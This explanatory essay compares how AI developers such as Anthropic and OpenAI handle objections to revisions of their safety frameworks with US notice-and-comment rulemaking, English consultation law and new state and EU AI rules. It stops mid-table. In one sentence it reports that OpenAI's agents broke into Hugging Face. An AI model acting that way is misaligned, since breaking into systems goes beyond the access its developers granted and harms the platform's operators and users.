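# How AI Developers Should Respond to Objections When They Revise Their Safety Frameworks

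## What are AI safety frameworks, and who objects when they change?

An AI safety framework is a published policy that explains how an AI developer will manage the most severe risks from its models. The developer lists the dangerous capabilities it watches for, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. When a model reaches that level of capability, the developer must apply stronger safeguards or reconsider whether to go ahead. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filters on a model's output, limits on who may use it, and security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

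METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September, and in May 2024 sixteen companies committed at a summit in Seoul to writing their own. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included a plan to update the policy over time, one of only a few elements they had in common.

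Updates to a safety framework draw objections, which are stated reasons for thinking that the framework or the change is wrong, unclear, too weak or too strict. Objections can come from any stakeholder, meaning anyone who is affected by the framework or has a recognised interest in it, including users, employees, researchers, rival firms, governments and the public.

### What a framework contains

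OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has the same two thresholds, High and Critical.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then tighten security and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal panel, the Safety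 Advisory Group, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and must log the changes. Outsiders have no part in this procedure, so unless Anthropic asks for their views in advance, they can object only after it has decided.

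### How often developers revise, and why

Anthropic brought out nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds, less prescriptive safeguards, longer gap between rounds of testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
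| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard, with no requirement to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see fully unredacted risk reports |

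Version 3.4 was apparently still the latest in mid-November, since *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no dated entry on the company's policy page later than a risk report from August. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News), which relays a TechCrunch story about a stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic is considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its models. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

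Developers make many revisions after trying to follow their own rules. Anthropic at first required itself to test its models every three months, but found that this led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, so version 2.0 of its policy extended the interval to six months. On the web page where it tracks the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its definition of the interval was ambiguous. Developers also make revisions when their view of the danger changes. Anthropic's policy once automatically required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic later decided that these abilities, at the level it had originally set, did not warrant stronger safeguards, and changed the policy to require more testing at that level instead.

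OpenAI's reasons for revising its framework in 2025 had more to do with the pace of releases. Better models were coming out more often, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up. It also moved persuasion (using AI to manipulate opinion, for example in elections) out of the framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its other policies.

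Competition is a more contentious reason. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, must acknowledge it publicly, and must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic changed more in its February 2026 rewrite. Until then it had promised, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards; now it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. (Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.)

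Laws and safety frameworks also influence each other. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, while GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. However, a new law need not lead to a new version of a framework. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents, which keeps its main policy focused but gives readers more than one text to compare.

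### Who objects, and what they can do if ignored

Customers can take their business elsewhere. Employees can resign or speak out, and they often know more than anyone else who objects. Anthropic has committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, and to not using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Job candidates have some leverage too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his claim that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the claim deserves some caution because Amodei is describing his own firm's good influence.

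Researchers can publish their objections, and campaign groups can organise. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short item that the Swedish site Techkoll wrote with AI, reports that the Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that builds itself. Legislators can hold hearings or pass laws requiring what a developer won't promise. Attorneys general can investigate whether a company has followed its published framework, and California's can seek civil penalties under SB 53.

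These people do not all want the same thing. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They disagreed about pace rather than the text of a framework, but a framework that makes a company wait can provoke the same disagreement. Stricter standards also don't satisfy everyone who wants more caution. In an essay at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to meet higher safety and security standards, as Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the essay, still called the standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

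Complaints that a rule is too strict are harder to find in public. In the notes and changelog at the end of Anthropic's policy, they mostly appear as the company's own reasons for a change, such as that the testing interval was too short or that a fixed list of controls was "overly rigid". Judging from a few documents, these objections seem to come mostly from inside a company before a revision, while objections that a framework is too weak come mostly from outside afterwards. If so, a developer that looks only at the public reaction to a new version will get a one-sided view of what shaped it.

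### Four kinds of objection

Objections differ in what would settle them, and evidence can in principle settle those that allege a factual error. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed. METR was disputing how Anthropic applied its framework rather than how it had worded it, but better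 data could resolve this kind of dispute.

An ambiguous threshold needs better wording. In version 3.0 Anthropic described the same threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could mean doubling the rate at which capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce a gain close to that.

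Anthropic adopted the stricter reading in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant or slowing. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Clarifying a policy can also change its substance. On its web page, Anthropic presents the 3.1 edits as leaving the policy's substance largely unchanged, but in its changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

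Disagreements about acceptable risk are harder to resolve. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One was that the company's rewritten policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic doesn't dispute that it changed the commitments. The two sides could agree on every fact about the models and on what the policy means, and still disagree about how much risk one company may impose on the grounds that others would impose it anyway.

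A complaint about process concerns how a developer reached or announced a decision, and it can stand even if the decision was right. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner reports that Anthropic used an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November to declare that it had now met its AI research threshold. Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader might agree with the determination and still object to learning of it from a securities filing.

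### Receiving, considering, answering and accepting

A company that claims to have listened to an objection may mean that it received, considered, answered or accepted it. It has received the objection if the text reached someone responsible for the matter. It has considered the objection if people with the power to change the framework weighed the reasons. It has answered if it told the objector or the public what it decided and why. It has accepted the objection if it changed the framework or its practice in response. A company can answer an objection without considering it, or consider it without answering.

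Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels through which staff can report suspected breaches of their safety frameworks, and OpenAI's also takes concerns about how the company implements its framework. Neither company describes its channel as a place to argue that a rule itself is bad. Anthropic has a more definite arrangement for considering internal feedback, at least for its risk reports. Feedback on a draft goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. Under this procedure, Anthropic does not promise to reply to whoever wrote the feedback.

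Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's complaint about redactions in a public post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said he thought the company had made the right call. He added that it was still weighing the pros and cons. He explained that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, so METR knows the company's reasons even if it disagrees with them.

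Readers pointed out ambiguous wording in version 3.0. Anthropic changed the text about five weeks after that rewrite and publicly explained what had been unclear. But it did not say who the readers were or list any comments it had turned down, so outsiders cannot tell how many other objections it considered and rejected.

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has accepted an objection. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's declaration that it had met the AI research threshold came five days after METR published its review, and only days after Ajeya Cotra of METR had said publicly that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Despite this timing, an outsider can't tell from Anthropic's stated grounds whether METR's objection played any part. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what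 it expects from future models, and expressly not on what it had observed in current ones, so it conceded nothing about the models of July.

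## What must a public authority do with objections to a proposed rule?

Before a US federal agency makes or changes a rule that binds people, it must usually publish a proposal, let the public comment, and explain the rule it finally adopts. This procedure is called notice and comment, and Congress enacted it in 1946 in what is now section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. English public bodies have looser duties, which judges worked out case by case. Neither set of duties covers a private company's own policies, so Anthropic can rewrite its policy first and hear outsiders' objections afterwards. But both have prompted decades of argument over what it means to take an objection seriously.

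### From proposal to final rule

The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. There, it must explain how people can take part, cite its legal authority, and describe either the substance of the proposed rule or the issues. The current text of the section on *rule making* also requires the agency to point readers to a short plain-language summary on regulations.gov.

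Anyone interested may then send in written data, views or arguments. The agency doesn't have to hold a hearing, and the Act sets no minimum period for comments, though agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People who miss the comment period or think of an objection later can petition the agency at any time to amend or repeal the rule.

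A person harmed by the rule can challenge it in federal court. Under section 706 of the Act, the court must set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether its choice follows rationally from the facts it found, but they may not replace the agency's judgement with their own.

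### Where the duty to answer comes from

Judges have inferred that agencies must disclose their data and reply to comments, though Section 553 does not explicitly require either. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal rules, gave its reasons in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The Commission had restricted the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show because it feared that cable companies would buy up programmes people had been watching for free, a practice known as "siphoning".

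The court reasoned that people cannot usefully criticise a proposal unless they know what led the agency to it, so the agency must disclose in detail its thinking and the data it relied on. The court also held that "the opportunity to comment is meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points". It added that judges have to check that the agency considered the relevant factors, and they can't do that if the agency left no record of the main arguments and why it reacted to them as it did.

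One dispute in the case shows what the court wanted. The broadcaster ABC had estimated how much pay cable could spend on a single programme in 1980. It started with 75.4 million households and assumed that 97% would have a television, 35% of those would have cable, 80% of those could get a pay channel, 15% of those would subscribe, and half of the subscribers would watch, which left about 1.5 million homes. If each home paid $2.25 and 35% of that went to the programme's supplier, pay cable could offer about $1.2 million. A network might pay $1.5 million for two showings of a blockbuster film. ABC and others concluded that cable could outbid free television.

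The court pointed out that this compared cable's future income with the networks' past spending. The Justice Department had also argued that the networks had monopoly power, in which case they might be able to bid much more and still earn a normal return. The Commission never assessed that argument. The judges said they would have faced a different question if the Commission had "evaluated and rejected" it. The Commission was free to disagree with the Justice Department, but it couldn't rely on ABC's conclusion without examining the obvious challenge to it.

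The Commission had also kept a ban on advertising on pay channels, apparently because the ban had raised "little dissent". The court did not accept this as a justification, because a rule needs a reason of its own even if nobody objects to it.

In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court stated as settled law that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. The duty to disclose data is less secure. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Court told lower courts to stop adding procedures that Congress had not required, and in 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued that the disclosure duty was hard to reconcile with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. Lower courts have continued to apply the duty. The practical case for disclosure seems strong for both experts and objectors who repeat others' points, because people can only guess about evidence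 they haven't seen.

### Which comments are significant

An agency has to answer only significant comments, meaning those that, if right, would call for a change in the rule or undercut the reasoning behind it. A federal appeals court worked out much of this standard in 1973, in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, a case about dust from cement kilns.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited new kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed in. It relied partly on a test at a plant in Pennsylvania, but manufacturers did not get the details until April 1972, four months after EPA had adopted the rule. One manufacturer gave them to an engineer, Ralph Striker. EPA had reported a result of 0.202 pounds from one run, but Striker recalculated it as about 0.404.

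The kiln had comfortably met the standard by EPA's figure but failed it by Striker's. The court had already sent the matter back once so that EPA could consider criticism like this, but EPA only added Striker's analysis to the file. The judges sent it back again and told EPA to respond, though they said they were not requiring an answer to every comment. A critic must show that someone made a mistake and why it could have affected the result.

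METR's challenge to Anthropic's estimate of AI research acceleration had the same form, because the figures were so close to the threshold that a modest error could have changed the conclusion. A comment that simply called the threshold reckless would give an agency much less to answer. Under the test, the number of people who send the same comment also makes no difference, which matters when campaigns or machines can produce thousands of them.

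Challengers and the agency must both put their arguments on the record before a dispute over a rule reaches court. In *Portland Cement* the court said that challengers should normally raise only points they had already put to the agency, since otherwise they could save their best arguments for the judges. It also refused to let EPA's lawyers replace the agency's stated reasons with new ones, after they tried to play down tests that EPA had cited when it published the rule.

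### When a changed rule needs another round

If an agency takes comments seriously, its final rule will often differ from its proposal. It does not have to restart the rulemaking process after every change, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. They ask whether interested people should have realised that the change was possible and that they ought to comment on it.

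In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), the Department of Agriculture had proposed changes to a food programme for mothers and young children. It discussed sugar in cereal and juice, but proposed to keep allowing flavoured milk, as it always had. The department then removed flavoured milk after some commenters asked it to. A federal appeals court ordered the department to reopen the question. It held that chocolate makers had not had fair warning, since they had no reason to defend flavoured milk when the department was proposing to keep it.

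The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). The Department of Labor had proposed to narrow an exemption from wage rules for carers employed by care agencies, but then left it unchanged. The justices thought readers of the proposal could have foreseen this, because a regulator that proposes a change may always decide against it.

### Ohio v. EPA

The deciding question in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) was whether EPA had properly answered an objection, and the U.S. Supreme Court split five to four.

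Wind carries ozone pollution across state borders, and the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its emissions from contributing significantly to bad air in other states. EPA tightened its ozone standard in 2015 and later decided that more than 20 states had submitted inadequate plans for doing this. In April 2022 it proposed a single federal plan to replace them. The final plan, issued a year later, covered 23 states.

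EPA had listed ways to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and calculated what each would cost per ton. It estimated how much downwind ozone levels would fall if polluters adopted these measures. Then it looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending would achieve very little, and applied the same cost level to every covered state.

Commenters warned that EPA's rejection of the state plans might not survive in court. If EPA then had to treat those plans differently, they wrote, it would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution". EPA responded with a severability clause, under which EPA's own plan would continue to apply to the remaining states if any state dropped out. It explained that this would protect public health and let people rely on the rule when planning. Courts then blocked EPA's rejections for 12 of the 23 states.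 Those 12 states together accounted for over 70% of the emissions that EPA had meant to address.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that the remaining states and the companies suing with them would probably win. States differ in their industries and existing controls, so the most cost-effective measures for 23 states might not be the most cost-effective for 11, and EPA had not explained why they would be. The severability clause showed that EPA knew of the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". Gorsuch accepted that there might well be a good answer, but said the final rule did not contain it.

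EPA gave a fuller answer in April 2024, after the justices had heard the case. It said that each polluter's obligations depended on what that type of plant could cost-effectively achieve, so the number of states made no difference. The majority would not consider this answer, because the Clean Air Act confines the court to the record that existed when EPA issued the rule. The majority also declined to require EPA to analyze every possible combination of states. EPA only had to explain why the plan would still make sense without some of them.

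Justice Barrett, in a dissent joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, found no comment that clearly said the cost calculations would change if states left the finished plan. The sentence about new modelling came from a section complaining that EPA had proposed its own plan before it had finished rejecting the states' plans. EPA answered that complaint by saying that it had a legal deadline and could not wait. EPA had published nearly 1,100 pages of responses, and Barrett did not think one unexplained sentence among thousands of pages of comments gave the agency fair notice.

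Barrett also thought the objection was probably wrong. EPA had used national data to set its limits. For example, it estimated that fully running one type of pollution control, which many power plants already had, would cost about $1,600 per ton, and that number would be the same with 11 states or 23. Some commenters had asked EPA to use data only from the covered states, and it had refused and explained why. Under the Clean Air Act, courts can overturn a rule for a procedural error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would have been significantly different without the error. Barrett doubted that a longer explanation would have changed the rule.

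I find Barrett more convincing about the comments, which did not spell the objection out. But I find Gorsuch more convincing about EPA's reply. The government's own lawyers insisted that EPA had considered whether the plan could work in a subset of states. If it had, it could have written down what it concluded. The explanation it gave in 2024 would have fitted into a few paragraphs.

The majority's approach has a drawback, though. If an agency must identify the serious point in every vague sentence, it will write longer and more defensive documents, and opponents will have an incentive to hint at objections instead of arguing them. The ruling was also only preliminary. The Court suspended the plan while the case continued, for the parties that had asked, and did not finally decide whether the plan was unlawful.

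### What an agency can refuse or avoid

An agency may reject every comment it receives, as long as it responds to the significant ones and gives sound reasons. Section 553 doesn't require notice and comment for rules about military and foreign affairs, agency management and personnel, or public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Unless another statute requires it, an agency can also skip notice and comment for internal procedures, general statements of policy, and interpretive rules, in which the agency tells the public how it reads the law.

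*Perez* was about an interpretive rule. The Department of Labor said in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay, said in 2006 that they were not, and returned to its original position in 2010, all without asking for comments. Under a doctrine of the appeals court in Washington, an agency needed notice and comment to significantly change a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Harvard Law Review's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* traces the doctrine to a worry that agencies would use interpretations to rewrite regulations without the usual safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the doctrine because the Act contains no such requirement. The drawback for the agency is that an interpretive rule does not have the force of law.

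A safety framework probably resembles a general statement of policy more than a binding regulation, because the developer is announcing how it intends to use its own discretion. A federal agency that published a similar document about itself might not have to take comments either, so it would be unfair to say that developers escape a duty every public body would have in their position. A framework is more like a regulation where it contains firm commitments that other people rely on.

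An agency can also skip the procedure for "good cause", if notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Examples include issuing an emergency safety order and correcting a typing error. The agency has to publish this finding with its reasons, and a court can review it. Agencies have often used the exceptions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that they had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

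In April 2025 President Trump pushed the exceptions further by telling agencies to repeal regulations that conflicted with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. The theory was that comments are unnecessary if the law requires the repeal anyway, but commenters would often dispute whether a regulation really conflicts with a decision. The ten decisions included *Ohio v. EPA*, which itself faulted an agency for not answering a comment.

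Other officials relied on the Act's exemptions for certain subjects. In March 2025 the secretary of state declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders were foreign affairs functions. In the same month the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew its 1971 promise to take comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts, which the Act exempts. American courts had treated such promises as binding until they were withdrawn, but the department was free to withdraw this one and did so without consulting anybody.

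### Consultation in English law

England has no equivalent of section 553. A public body has to consult if a statute tells it to, if it has promised to or has always done so in the past, or, exceptionally, if it would be plainly unfair not to. Judges then decide whether it consulted properly, mostly by applying four principles from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute about school closures:

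- The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for the proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
- It must allow adequate time.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom endorsed these principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). The government had replaced a national benefit that helped poorer people pay council tax, the local property tax, and had given councils less money to run their own schemes. Haringey proposed to cover the shortfall by reducing support for working-age claimants. It consulted them, as the law required, but its documents implied that the government's cut made lower support unavoidable. The council could instead have raised council tax, cut other services or used its reserves.

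The justices unanimously found the consultation unlawful. A public body doesn't always have to discuss the options it has rejected, but here fairness required the council to explain, at least briefly, what those options were and why it had rejected them. The people consulted were among the poorest in the borough, and the council could not assume that they knew the alternatives. The court only declared that the council had acted unlawfully. It did not order a new consultation because the scheme was already running and it thought such an order would be disproportionate.

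A public body that consults must meet these standards even if the law did not require it to consult, as the Court of Appeal held in *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). The health authority had promised Miss Coughlan, who was severely disabled, a home for life in a facility that it later decided to close. She won because the authority broke that promise without sufficient justification, not because its consultation was flawed.

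The judges in *Coughlan* also remarked that "consultation is not litigation". A public body need not publish every submission or disclose all the advice it has received, and it has no general duty to answer each significant point in writing. UK government guidance tells departments to publish a response, normally within 12 weeks, but the guidance isn't legally binding. An English objector may therefore get less of an answer than an American one. But the first Gunning principle gives her a better chance of being heard early, whereas a US agency has often done most of its thinking before it publishes a proposal.

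### Why a private company is not bound

The *Coughlan* rule is part of public law, and English courts enforce it through judicial review, a procedure for challenging how a body exercises a public function. Private organisations are occasionally subject to judicial review. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the decisions of a private panel that regulated company takeovers, because the panel exercised great power over a whole market and the government had built its own regulation around the panel. In 1992 the same court refused to review the Jockey Club, which governed British horse racing, because the club's power over racehorse owners came from their agreement with it.

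An AI developer that revises its safety framework looks much less like a public body than the takeover panel did. It sets rules for its own conduct under its ordinary powers as a company, and it has no authority over anyone else's. Its decisions don't become a public function just because they could affect millions of people. The US procedure doesn't apply to it either, since the *Administrative Procedure Act* covers only federal agencies.

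A developer could therefore invite comments on a draft, allow two days for them and read none of them, without breaking either body of law. If it promised commenters something specific, or misled them about what it would do, they might have a claim under a contract or another statute, but not under consultation law.

| | US notice and comment | English consultation | A company's voluntary consultation |
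|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be asked? | The public, unless an exemption applies | Whoever a statute, promise or past practice entitles to it; if voluntary, those the body chooses, subject to fairness | Nobody; the company chooses |
| What must be disclosed? | The proposal or the issues, the legal authority and, under case law, the data relied on | Enough reasons for an intelligent response, sometimes including rejected options | Nothing, unless the company has promised it or another law requires it |
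| Is a reply due? | Yes, to significant comments | No general duty to reply, but the body must consider responses conscientiously | No |
| Who can enforce it? | Someone the rule harms, in a federal court | Someone with a sufficient interest, through judicial review | Nobody under consultation law |
| What is the remedy? | The court can suspend the rule, set it aside or send it back to the agency | The court can quash the decision or declare it unlawful, and may refuse to order a new consultation | Public criticism, or customers and staff leaving |

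## Must an AI developer answer objections to its own framework?

Several governments have written rules for safety frameworks since 2025, and unlike consultation law, these rules apply to private companies. A developer may have to publish its framework, follow it, and give reasons for changing it. The rules in California, New York and the European Union don't require developers to consult the public before a change or reply to critics afterwards, and the law in Illinois probably doesn't either.

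### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

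The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and updates the framework. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could apparently meet the update requirement by describing a procedure that involves no outsiders.

SB 53 requires each company to review its framework at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material". A company can also work under its new rules for most of a month before anyone outside can read them, and it doesn't have to mention objections in its justification. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a court can send a rule back because the agency ignored a significant comment, but SB 53 gives nobody a similar power when a company's justification leaves out the obvious criticism.

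A dishonest justification is legally riskier than a brief one. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would plausibly break the law if it announced that outside experts had endorsed a weaker safeguard when they had opposed it, but it might not if it left the experts out of the announcement.

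Each banned statement, missing document, unreported safety incident or breach of the company's own framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

Two provisions come close to requiring a reply. One requires a developer releasing a new model to publish a report that includes a way for people to contact it, but doesn't require the developer to answer them. The other requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents report concerns anonymously, to update them monthly on the investigation and what the company has done, and to share the reports and responses with directors every quarter.

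However, this channel covers only violations of the law and specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. An engineer couldn't use it just because she thinks a new threshold is badly worded, but she might be able to if she believed in good faith that the wording would let a dangerous model through.

SB 53 places a duty to consider outside opinion on the state rather than on developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must take into account input from academics, industry and the open-source community.

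### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that produced that version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rules on yearly reviews, justifications and false statements almost word for word.

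New York's wording might help objectors slightly, because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each item in the framework, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. A vague account of the update procedure may therefore be harder to defend in New York. New York's penalties can also be larger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment.

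New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. State agencies there normally have to take public comments on proposed rules. People who want developers to consult could use that process to ask for a consultation requirement, if the office has the power to impose one.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest of the law as closely tracking California's and New York's, with stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports. This similarity is the main reason to think Illinois also does not require companies to answer the public.

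The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission yearly audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) from Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Carahsoft also lists a 30-day deadline for publishing material changes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that companies must update their frameworks annually and that the law regulates the publication of audit results.

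Audits could help someone who suspects that a company isn't following its framework, because an auditor with inside access can check, and the published result would amount to an answer. Audits would do much less for someone who thinks the framework is too weak, since a company can fully comply with a weak framework. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (*SB 53*), but the legislature dropped them before passing the bill.

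### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) as one way to show that they comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art" and to reassess them at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined a framework or their adherence to it.

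Each update needs a change log that explains how and why the company changed the framework. The company must give the full text to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Signatories don't have to consult the public about an update or reply to critics. But a good enough objection could force a company to act. If a researcher shows that a safeguard fails, for example, the company may have reasonable grounds to think its framework is inadequate, in which case it must reassess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, also promises a plan to correct any departure from the code that an assessment finds.

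The Commission can demand information from developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company ignores a critic's letter, the critic may therefore do better by persuading the Commission to ask the same question.

### Voluntary promises

At the Seoul summit, companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks and in checking whether their frameworks are adequate and followed. A company can keep this promise by saying that it involves none of them. Even so, objectors can fairly ask any signatory how it involves outsiders, and a company would be embarrassed to answer that it doesn't.

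On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures could improve how a company checks itself, but none requires it to hear from the public.

### What the companies' own rules require

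Since the law leaves consultation to developers, it matters what they have promised to do when they change their frameworks.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
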